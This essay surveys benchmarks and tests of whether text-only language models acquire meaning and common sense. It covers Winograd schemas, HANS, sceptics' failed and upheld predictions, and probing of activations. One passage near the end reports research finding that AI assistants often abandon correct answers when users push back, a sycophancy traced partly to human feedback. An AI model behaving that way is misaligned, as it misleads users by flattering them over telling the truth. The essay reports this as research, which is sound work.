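Three years later, models first trained on large amounts of text came close to the human score of about 95%. The 2018 figure below comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts | 58% |
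| 2018 | 285 schema sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Previously unreleased schemas, recast as questions about what follows from a sentence | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The 273 sentences again | 90.1% |

Some of the sentences were easier than their designers intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A program could choose the roof just because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, but a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57%. A model also can't score 90% by ignoring the word that changes between the two sentences of a pair. In a set made up entirely of pairs, a model that gets 10% of the sentences wrong must get both sentences right in at least 80% of the pairs. The June 2019 result also makes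 it unlikely that the models had just memorised published answers.

Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Yanai Elazar and others that offers other explanations for the scores, namely lax scoring, leftover cues in the sentences and leakage from the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. Their analysis covered models with additional training on similar problems, but not the later models that had no such training.

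### The designers' verdict

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, were among those who declared it defeated in 2022. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to score, but did not adequately measure common sense. They thought it had been a mistake to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve a pronoun just because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that clever techniques would solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding.

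This verdict is reasonable as a judgment of what a pass proves. The schemas cover few of the subjects that common sense deals with, and a model might be able to use a fact about size to resolve a pronoun but not for anything else. Kocijan and colleagues also point to nonsensical answers that language models gave to other questions. But the models could have made these errors either because they had passed the test without common sense or because they had acquired some and applied it unreliably, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The score does show that the designers were wrong about the value of a large corpus, which helped a great deal.

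A larger test called WinoGrande was meant to fix these faults. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 items, giving each worker a random topic to prevent repetition. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), they then trained many simple classifiers on the numerical representations that a language model produced for the items. They discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, because a hidden pattern in the data might have revealed the answer. They repeated this process until 12,282 items remained.

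*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people score 94% on WinoGrande and that the best model initially scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% with a few examples in the prompt, and the largest Llama 2 model, which is text-only, reached 80.2%. The filter made the test harder but could not guarantee good questions. Kocijan and colleagues found that the items often broke Levesque's rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap between models and people is due to the items.

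### Inference by word overlap

Two experiments from 2019 found models using shortcuts. The first tested whether models could judge if one sentence, the premise, entails another. BERT, a text-trained model from 2018, scored 84.1% on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, after further training on 392,702 examples from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT was often just checking whether the words in the two sentences matched.

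The sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. But that rule also wrongly predicts that the premise entails "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training would rarely penalize a model for using it.

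McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. A word-matching rule gave the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The test covered three such rules, based on shared words in any order, unbroken strings of words, and complete clauses. BERT was almost always right when the rule was right, but usually failed when the rule was wrong. It got 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

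Online workers also made mistakes on HANS, but about equally often whether the correct answer was yes (75% accuracy) or no (77%). They scored 76% overall, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's errors were almost all in one direction, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low average would be.

BERT may still have learned the relevant grammar, since other experiments had found that it could tell subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the MNLI examples, which had not made clear that this difference mattered for inference. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT did very well on new examples of the same kinds. It also improved on some kinds they had left out, but on others it learned a new shortcut. After training on many passive sentences where the answer was no,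 it answered no to every passive sentence where the answer was yes.

### Choosing the missing step in an argument

The second experiment used a test of arguments. Each item consists of a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Assumption A: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
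- Assumption B: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The right answer is A, and choosing it seems to require some knowledge of monopolies and search engines. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reported that simple models did no better than chance and concluded that looking at words and phrases was not enough. BERT's best run, however, scored 77%, about three points below people without training in the task.

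Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined how BERT did well on a test that asks which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. They removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, which left no argument to understand. BERT still chose correctly 71% of the time. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items. Choosing that assumption gave the right answer in 61% of those items. Other common words were similar cues.

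Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right answer is B, although neither assumption has changed. Every cue in the assumptions now pointed to the right answer in one copy and the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is hard to dispute for this model and this training set, because the shortcuts account for the original score and BERT did no better than chance once they stopped working. But BERT had only 1,210 examples to learn the task from, and they were full of accidental hints, so the experiment does not show that text cannot teach a model to follow an argument.

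### How later models did

Later models' results are better documented for HANS. The table includes only pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so always answering yes would score 0%. The 2019 figures are averages over the five kinds of pair that McCoy and colleagues built for each rule. The GPT-4 figures come from *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), and the most recent BERT figures from *UNMASK* (2026).

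| Misleading rule | BERT, McCoy and colleagues | GPT-4, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* | BERT, *UNMASK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 16% | 92–94% | 10% |
| Unbroken string of words | 4% | 46–48% | 1% |
| Complete clause | 16% | 35–49% | 5% |

GPT-4 had largely overcome the shortcut about words in any order, but not the other two. These results describe a model from early 2023, not current systems. The 2026 BERT result shows that an old model still learns the old shortcut from ordinary training, but it isn't evidence that language models have failed to advance.

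Models with additional training on inference improved unevenly too. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) report best HANS scores of 98.9% on pairs about word order, 71.2% on clauses and 70.3% on unbroken strings. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a more carefully made set of inference examples, and its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS. This supports the earlier suspicion that the training examples were a large part of the problem.

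The most relevant results for text-only models come from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on HANS and four other inference tests. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on four of the five. One example improved their accuracy significantly, and a few more helped further. A single example can hardly teach a model what sentences mean, so at least part of the initial failure was probably a failure to identify what the question required.

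The models still had trouble with ANLI, a test that people wrote specifically to make leading models fail. None scored above 70% on the hardest part. But on MNLI, many of the remaining errors were debatable. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's answers that had been marked wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

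### Controls for shortcuts and memorised answers

The most direct way to check for shortcuts is to alter the test items. Researchers change an item slightly so that the right answer changes, as Levesque did with "big" and "small", or reword it so that the answer should stay the same. *WinoWhat* paraphrases every sentence in WinoGrande's validation set. A model that relies on the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases.

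Gupta and colleagues grouped closely related test items that have different answers and counted how often a model got every item in a group right. The model they tested, Flan-T5, did this much less often than it answered the original items correctly. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that gets 90% of items right, with its errors spread at random, will get all four items in a group right only about 66% of the time. A low group score is evidence of a shortcut only if it is clearly lower than the model's error rate on single items would produce by chance.

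Altering test items does not solve contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers are in the training data. Madaan and colleagues looked for strings of eight tokens that a test item shared with the training text, then compared a model's score on the whole test with its score on the items without much overlap. They found little or no overlap for HANS. Large parts of MNLI did overlap, probably because it takes many of its premises from public texts, but this had virtually no effect on the scores. Such a search can miss paraphrases or translations of test items, so a finding of contamination is stronger evidence than a finding of none.

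Fresh items are a better safeguard, as long as researchers write them after a model's training ends and keep them private. Davis wrote 60 schemas in 2015 that were still unpublished when Kocijan and colleagues wrote their account. But private items can share a pattern with published ones, and a model can learn that pattern without seeing the private items. A convincing test therefore needs items that are both new and altered. People should take it too, because a model's low score means little if the questions are unclear.

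### Good at language, uneven at thought

The mixed results are less surprising if language ability has more than one part. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning logically, working out what people intend and keeping track of a situation.

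Mahowald and colleagues based this distinction on evidence that the human brain uses different mechanisms for formal and functional competence. *Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage, have trouble with grammar but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what others are thinking. Language models seemed to have the opposite problem, with surprisingly good formal competence but "spotty" functional competence that often depended on special training or added components.

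Bender and Koller predicted a more general failure for any system trained only on form. Mahowald and colleagues allow that such a system may do well on some tasks that require meaning and badly on others, and the results so far fit their account better. For example, text-trained models learned to resolve the trophy sentence, which requires the functional ability to grasp the situation.

The account has its own difficulties. BERT failed on HANS because it had not learned to use its grammar for inference, not simply because it lacked formal competence or knowledge of the world. It already had much of the grammar, and the HANS sentences require little worldly knowledge. The distinction is also awkward to use in a debate about meaning, because *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts the meanings of individual words as formal competence.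 A model could therefore master "form" in this sense and still have learned something that Bender and Koller would call meaning.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to sharply separating language from thought, because the two may depend on each other as a child develops even if adults use separate mechanisms for them. This objection matters less for predictions about machines, which need not develop as children do. A more serious weakness is that predicting "uneven performance" fits almost any set of results unless someone specifies in advance which tasks models will fail.

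### Results that would count

Kocijan and colleagues' discussion of the trophy suggests a better test than another set of pronoun questions. If an object doesn't fit in a container, it won't fit in a smaller one either. People use this fact when they follow a story about packing, choose a box, put a picture on a page or pour milk into a bottle. Researchers could write new questions about all of these tasks, including versions in which familiar words point to the wrong answer, and give them to people and to text-only models.

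Suppose a model did well on the pronouns but scored near chance on the other questions, which people found easy, even after seeing examples of what was required. That would be good evidence that it had learned a way to resolve pronouns and not a general fact about size. If it did about as well as people on every version, and most of its errors were on questions that people also disagreed about, a shortcut would be unlikely, and the performance claim would be false for this kind of task. Someone who shares Searle's view that no behaviour proves understanding could accept that result without changing their mind about what the model understands.

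Both sides would have to agree beforehand how large a drop counts as failure. They would also have to accept less convenient tests, since Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can measure common sense. The researchers suggest having a system read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. These tests are harder to score than a choice between a trophy and a suitcase, but accidental cues are less likely to give away the answer.

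## Which failures were predicted, and what happened

The two sides have rarely agreed on a test beforehand, but several sceptics named tasks that a system trained on text would fail. Bender and Koller gave four in 2020. Arthur Glenberg, co-author of the experiment on opening and closing drawers, had written with David Robertson in 2000 that statistics about words cannot distinguish sensible from senseless uses of objects. He returned to this claim with Cameron Jones, a doctoral student in cognitive science, in The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don’t know what they’re saying* (2023).

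In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, published a set of GPT-3's blunders. Marcus later looked back at what had become of such blunders in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the most quoted example in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. *AI and the limits of language*, by Browning and LeCun, added several more that year.

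The table calls a prediction wrong if a text-only model later did what the prediction ruled out.

| Author and date | Claim | Test | Outcome | Text-only? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenberg and Robertson, 2000 | Word statistics can't separate sensible from senseless uses of objects | Compare two uses of an object | GPT-3 could in part, and GPT-4 got three of three items right | GPT-3 yes, GPT-4 no | Held for two decades, then only in part |
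| Bender and Koller, 2020 | "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" | Finish the sum | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers | Yes | Wrong |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A learner of form can't help someone fight off a bear with sticks | Ask for advice | GPT-3 gave passable advice after some coaxing | Yes | Wrong about the example |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A model trained only on Java code can't execute it | Give the output of a program | Base models get 60 to 70% of short Python functions right | Yes, but trained on more than code | Wrong in practice, strict version untested |
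| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Translation learned without translated sentences would seem to contradict them if it equalled supervised translation | Compare accuracy | It beat an old supervised system but not the best ones | Yes | Undecided |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 doesn't understand the situations it writes about | Continue short stories | Later models stopped making many of the errors | Yes | Examples out of date, diagnosis open |
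| LeCun, Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022 | No text-trained system will learn that an object moves with a pushed table | Ask what happens to the object | Chatbots answer correctly | Yes | Wrong |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022 | Language models have a memory of about a paragraph | Long conversations | Models accept book-length input but use it unevenly | Yes | Wrong about length |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022 | They can explain long division but not do it | Long calculations | Success depends on the length of the numbers | Yes, for short ones | Held in part |
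| Glenberg and Jones, The Decoder, 2023 | New objects with surprising uses will trip up GPT-4 | A cup and a light bulb | GPT-4 chose wrongly | No | Held when they made it |

The table omits one correct prediction of failure because it concerned a different kind of machine. Dreyfus predicted that Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts, would not produce common sense. Lenat had hoped Cyc would come to read ordinary books on its own, but it never did, though it found commercial customers. Dreyfus was right about rules and facts that people write by hand, but that gives little support to predictions about systems that don't need people to supply them with facts.

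### Three plus five

Bender and Koller had a mid-sized version of GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a conversation between fictional characters. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any "pure" language model, meaning one trained only to predict strings. This is the clearest prediction in the debate because it is about a specific task and allows no exceptions, so one text-only model that can add small numbers is enough to refute it.

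Such a model, GPT-3, already existed when they presented their paper in July 2020. OpenAI had described it in May. Given a few solved examples in the prompt, the largest version got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. It can't have copied many of these answers from its training text, because OpenAI found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions there. Some of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. OpenAI took this as a sign of calculation, though a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

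A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, about a thirteenth the size of the full model, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Both versions learned from the same kind of text with the same objective, and neither had any contact with the things people count. Bender and Koller had explained GPT-2's failure by saying that such tasks require a system to interpret language in an external world, here the world of arithmetic. If that was what GPT-2 lacked, a larger model of the same type should have lacked it too.

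GPT-3 still got only about 9% of five-digit additions right. Open models of a similar design, trained on a public text collection called the Pile, were more accurate on problems whose numbers appear often in that collection. Someone who has mastered addition doesn't find common numbers easier in this way. But notation also matters. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained a model on addition and changed only how the numbers were written. It failed to learn five-digit addition when numbers came in chunks such as "32", and struggled when they came as separate digits. Adding a marker for each digit's place, as in "3 10e1 2", solved the problem, so a missing link to the world can't explain these failures.

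Bender and Koller's own exception for explicitly marked text, such as a reading exercise with its answer key, better explains GPT-3's success at arithmetic. The web is full of lines like "3 + 5 = 8", in which the equals sign marks two expressions as having the same value. So they could have explained GPT-3's success by a principle they had already published. But anyone who had applied that principle beforehand would have predicted that a language model could learn arithmetic.

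### A bear and some sticks

The bear example was a looser test because nobody had defined a good answer. Bender and Koller first gave the castaway's plea to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a character named Robinson asks a survivalist for help. The advice in one continuation was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but gave useless advice because it did not know what the words meant.

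*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay by Julian Michael, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon gave some of these prompts to GPT-3. The model got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thought this missed the point. The bear was there to illustrate that the octopus can't deal with new concepts, anticipate someone's needs and invent a solution, and he thought half-remembered advice from the National Park Service required none of these abilities. He added that a system that needs a carefully engineered prompt would not be much help in an emergency.

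The complaint about prompts was fair in 2020 but stopped applying once instruction tuning and human feedback had trained later models to answer questions. Michael had anticipated why that might help. A base model continues text plausibly, and plausible text often contains jokes, stories and falsehoods. BERT filled the gap in "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird", which reveals little about what information it had about robins. Michael thought a model might have the abilities needed for arithmetic or for advice about bears even if no one had properly prompted it to use them.

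His defence of the bear as an illustration is partly convincing. Bender and Koller's main claim was that a system trained on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, and Alexander Koller said in a conference chat that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the system. This version of the claim was available from the start, and success on the bear example alone doesn't refute it. But they named the bear attack as the point where the octopus would fail the Turing test. They also ran the prompts on GPT-2 and attributed its failures to missing meaning. If those failures were evidence for their claim, a later model's success is some evidence against it.

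Leora Morgenstern, another designer of the Winograd Schema Challenge, gave a similar reply in 2015, before any statistical system had passed. Asked what it would mean if one did, she said that the challenge would then not be the test its designers thought it was. Michael considers this reasonable as a first reaction, but warns that anyone who always reacts this way is closed to all evidence.

### Running a program by reading it

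Bender and Koller expected that a model trained only on Java code would be unable to execute a program, and early experiments supported this. In 2021, Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google reported that even their best language models, with up to 137 billion parameters, generally could not predict a program's output for a given input.

In a later test called CRUXEval, the model has to give the exact output of 800 short Python functions, each with a given input. For example, if a function adds up the odd numbers in a list, the correct output for [3, 4, 5] is 8. Guessing rarely works because the answers are not multiple-choice. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 got 69.8% of the outputs right after seeing two solved examples, and the base version of the largest Llama 3.1 model got 59.9%. Both models are text-only. GPT-4 reached 81% when it could write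 out its reasoning first.

Some developers go further and train models on execution traces, which record the value of each variable after each line of a program runs. Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) on many of them. Bender and Koller would count a trace as more than form, since it shows directly what the code does, so a high score by such a model is not evidence against their claim. DeepSeek and Meta do not report training the two base models on traces, so those two are much better evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary code and text.

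Unlike the model in the thought experiment, these models were trained not only on code but also on tutorials, manuals and forum posts, where people often show a few lines of code followed by the result. Their training data also included unit tests. Bender and Koller had already conceded that a model might learn the meaning of Java from such tests, so this explanation of the outcome was available beforehand. But they added the condition that a developer must first equip the model to recognise the tests. Nobody seems to have done this for the base models, which learned from the tests, the tutorials and everything else by predicting the next token.

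The condition mattered because, without it, the claim is only that a model can't learn to run programs from a collection of code with no hints about how programs run. That may well be true, but real collections of code contain such hints, because the people who write code also need to know what it does.

### Translation without translated sentences

Bender and Koller had in mind the translation systems that Guillaume Lample and colleagues published in 2018. Such systems would threaten the argument only if they became as accurate as supervised ones, which learn from translated sentences. The usual measure of accuracy is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a person. Lample's system scored 28.1 from English to French. A year later, a system by Kaitao Song and colleagues scored 37.5, which beat an early supervised neural system from 2015. The best supervised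 system by then scored 45.6.

So whether the condition was met depends on the supervised systems chosen for comparison, and an unsupervised system had already outperformed one of them before Bender and Koller published. Later work also found that the method performs much worse when the languages are very different or the two collections of text cover different subjects, both of which are less of a problem for French and English.

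Large language models then made the original question harder to answer. When translating from German to English after a few examples, GPT-3 scored 40.6, slightly above the best supervised result OpenAI could find, although OpenAI doubted that this result was the true state of the art. GPT-3 did much worse from English to French, scoring 32.6. About 93% of its training text was English, and the results suggest that it had learned to write English far better than French.

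Nobody had given GPT-3 a set of translated sentences to learn from, but ordinary web text contains them. Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translation pairs in the training data of PaLM, a large Google model. When they removed such material from the training data of smaller models, translation got considerably worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. Accurate translation by a large language model therefore does not show that it learned from separate languages alone. But it is still contrary to what the argument would lead one to expect from a system trained on text.

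Bender and Koller deserve credit for publishing their alternative, that accurate translation might not require understanding, before large language models produced these results. But anyone who accepts that alternative should never have treated translation as a test of whether a system has learned meaning.

### Fanning the coals with a map

Glenberg and Robertson's experiment is the best one to follow over time because researchers repeated it with newer systems. Glenberg and Robertson studied affordances, the things an object allows a body to do with it. In one scenario, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. People immediately see that leaves would work and water would not, even if they have never read about anyone doing either.

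In 2000, the leading statistical models of word meaning compared words by the passages they occur in. Glenberg and Robertson used one such model, latent semantic analysis, to measure how close the sensible and the senseless object were to the rest of the story. People rated the sensible uses much higher than the senseless ones, but the model's measurements did not distinguish them. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people draw on their knowledge of what bodies can do with things, and that word statistics do not capture this knowledge.

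In 2022, Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with several neural language models, including GPT-3. Only GPT-3 gave the sensible uses reliably higher probabilities. Its probabilities accounted for about a third of the difference people saw between the two kinds of use. A text-only model had learned something that, according to the 2000 argument, word statistics could not provide, but it was still far from matching people.

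Glenberg and Jones, writing in The Decoder, gave three examples of GPT-3's errors. It ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning the coals of a barbecue, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun above a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work in a fast-food restaurant. They wrote that a system without hands, hair or a job cannot work out such uses on its own, and "can only fake them" if it has come across something similar on the internet.

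GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggested that it might have learned from earlier inputs, or that its greater size and its training on images had helped. The explanations based on earlier inputs and images fit their theory. They had already said that a model could copy an answer it had already been given, and someone who thinks text lacks sensory information would expect images to help. But the claim that understanding requires a body gives no reason to expect a larger model without one to do better, so if size turned out to be the reason, that would count against the theory.

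The three questions can't settle which explanation is right, because OpenAI had changed the size, the data and the tuning at the same time. The method had changed too. Jones and colleagues had compared the probabilities of words, but OpenAI did not reveal these for GPT-4 at the time, so the new test used direct questions instead. With only three items, a model that guessed would also get them all right one time in eight.

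In 2019, Yonatan Bisk, who later set out the five "world scopes", and colleagues introduced PIQA, a larger test of such questions about everyday physical tasks. One asks whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People got 95% right, the best model at the time got about 77%, and guessing would get 50%. DeepSeek's report gives 84.7% for the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and 85.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 base model, both text-only models tested without any solved examples in the prompt. Some of this may be recall, since OpenAI had flagged 29% of the questions as possibly present in GPT-3's training data. But removing those questions lowered GPT-3's score by only about three points, too little to explain results far above chance.

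On this evidence, models can learn a good deal from text about what people can do with things, but base models still make more mistakes than people do. Glenberg and Jones expected the remaining gaps to show up with unfamiliar objects. They asked GPT-4 whether a cup or a light bulb would be better for holding water with its bottom cut off, and it chose the cup. The light bulb is the right answer because its remaining end is closed, whereas a cup without a bottom is an open tube. This was a real failure, even though GPT-4 had been trained on images as well as text. But it was one question to one model in 2023, and now that it is in print, later models may have been trained on the answer.

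### A door, a saw and a glass of juice

Marcus had been collecting language models' mistakes since GPT-2. In one of his examples, a person puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. According to Marcus, LeCun replied at the time that these objections were only about mathematics, which nobody had trained the machines to do. Marcus answered that the problem was the lack of robust models of how events unfold over time, not mathematics.

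He and Davis then tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. In one story, the dining table is wider than the doorway, so the host has to remove the door to get the table into the living room. GPT-3 continued that the host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half. In another, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it, and GPT-3 added that the person was now dead.

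The first continuation is hard to defend. A table saw is built into a bench, so it is the wrong tool for cutting a door in its frame, and half a door would still block the table. The second can be explained more simply by the prompt's resemblance to a poisoning story than by ignorance about juice. The prompt describes a drink with something added and mentions that the drinker can't smell it, as such stories often do. A model that continues text plausibly might therefore produce a death even if it would have called the mixture harmless when asked directly. Marcus and Davis's method did not distinguish between these explanations.

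In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tested newer language models on old prompts by Marcus and reported that many of the errors had disappeared. Marcus wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that GPT's output had become more fluent and that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed", but that the central flaw had not changed. As evidence, he gave easy word problems that ChatGPT still got wrong after an update meant to improve its mathematics.

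His explanation was available beforehand, since he has blamed missing world models since 2019. This consistency is a strength, but it also shows that the list of mistakes is a poor test of his diagnosis. If fixing the mistakes doesn't change the diagnosis, they were weak evidence for it. To test the diagnosis, researchers have to look for world models directly inside the system, or say in advance which errors would persist in a system that lacks them.

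Errors on easy word problems did not persist. Meta reported that the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. When researchers at Scale AI wrote new, similar problems in 2024, some models did noticeably worse on them, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models showed little sign of this.

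### The object on the table

LeCun's example was meant to be simpler than any of these. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves with it. He said he believed no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it was, even a hypothetical "GPT-5000".

The prediction failed almost immediately. ChatGPT appeared before the end of the year, and chatbots, including text-only ones, now answer the question easily. LeCun's premise was also doubtful. Physics textbooks discuss objects on moving carts, and novels are full of people who bump into tables and spill drinks. More importantly, a text can imply facts it never states. For example, a child told that "a zebra is a horse with stripes" can infer that zebras have hooves.

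The correct answer is also less simple than the example suggests. The object moves with the table only while friction is strong enough to carry it along, which requires

a ≤ μg,

where a is the table's acceleration, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.4, the object begins to slip when the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 m/s². A marble would roll and lag far behind at any acceleration. Questions about a gentle push, a violent jerk, a book, a marble and a wet glass would make a much better test than the original, because "it moves with the table" is then sometimes the wrong answer.

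In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun also said that machines had less common sense than a house cat and that people give language too much importance. He thought babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, since they can hardly act on it. When asked whether YouTube contained enough data for a machine to learn to be a cat, he said he thought so, but he expected that a machine would have to act to learn the effects of its actions. His objection was thus mainly to text as a source of data, not to statistical prediction, which he regarded as the best available method of learning.

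Two years later, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun quantified the objection. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. A person would need 170,000 years to read that text. LeCun emphasized observation before the prediction failed, so he did not invent this explanation to save it. But the difference in quantity does not explain the outcome, because it can't show that any particular fact is missing from the text, and the fact about the table was not missing. He still maintains, as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI.

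### Long division and short memories

Browning and LeCun conceded more to language models than most sceptics did. They saw little point in withholding the word "understanding" from the models, and credited them with a genuine but shallow kind. They argued that a question usually has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that has to predict the right one must learn skills such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem. They compared this shallow understanding to that of a student who has picked up a subject's jargon, and to a mirror that seems deep but is a centimetre thick.

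They wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. Nobody can check this, because they didn't say what would count as approximating it. They did give some concrete signs of shallowness. A model could explain how to do long division without being able to do it, and could explain which words are offensive and then use them. It had the attention span and memory of "roughly a paragraph", so a person could trick it by being inconsistent every few minutes.

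The claim about calculation was partly right. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, although it could describe the method. So the gap between explaining and doing still existed a year after Browning and LeCun wrote about it. The gap narrows when a model writes down the intermediate steps. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had shown that training models to do this greatly improved their performance at long addition and executing programs. Few people can multiply large numbers in their heads either, so a fair comparison would let both people and models write out their steps.

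Browning and LeCun explained the gap by distinguishing knowledge about a skill from the skill itself. They had this explanation before the tests, and it fits a surfer or a pianist well. Long division is an odd example because people do it entirely by writing symbols on paper. By their own account of prediction, a model that repeatedly predicts the last line of a worked division should have to learn how to divide.

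The claim about memory was an exaggeration even in 2022. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is several pages. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, both text-only, accept up to 128,000 tokens, about as much as a novel. But a model may not use all the text it accepts. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long input while finding it at the beginning or the end.

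Users could still talk models with longer memory out of their answers. Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that they often gave in when a user challenged a correct answer. Browning and LeCun had described a very similar failure, in which a system goes along with whatever the user now claims, and thought it happened because the system could no longer access the earlier part of the conversation. In these tests, the earlier part was still in the input. Sharma and colleagues traced the behaviour partly to human feedback, because the people who rank answers sometimes prefer one that agrees with them to one that is correct.

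## Do text-trained models represent the world the text describes?

Marcus blamed language models' mistakes on a lack of world models, but lists of mistakes and successes can't show whether he was right. A model that correctly says which box Ann's key is in may have kept track of the key, or it may have named the last box mentioned. To find out which, researchers look for an internal world representation, a state inside the model that tracks the situation the text describes. Many call this a "world model", though LeCun uses that term more strictly, for a system that predicts how the world will change after an action.

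### Reading a model's activations and changing them

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each layer. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from these numbers.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model tracks whether a chest is empty. They run thousands of stories through it, save the list of activations at the word "chest", and label each list "empty" or "not empty" according to the story. They train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are only three: 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4. With weights of 2, 1 and −1, the total is 1.2, and the probe classifies the chest as empty because the total is above zero.

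An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may infer the situation the text describes instead of reading it from the model's activations. If the activations only record which words occurred, a powerful probe could learn that taking the last object out of a chest leaves it empty. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by running the same probe on an untrained network, whose activations still contain some information about the words.

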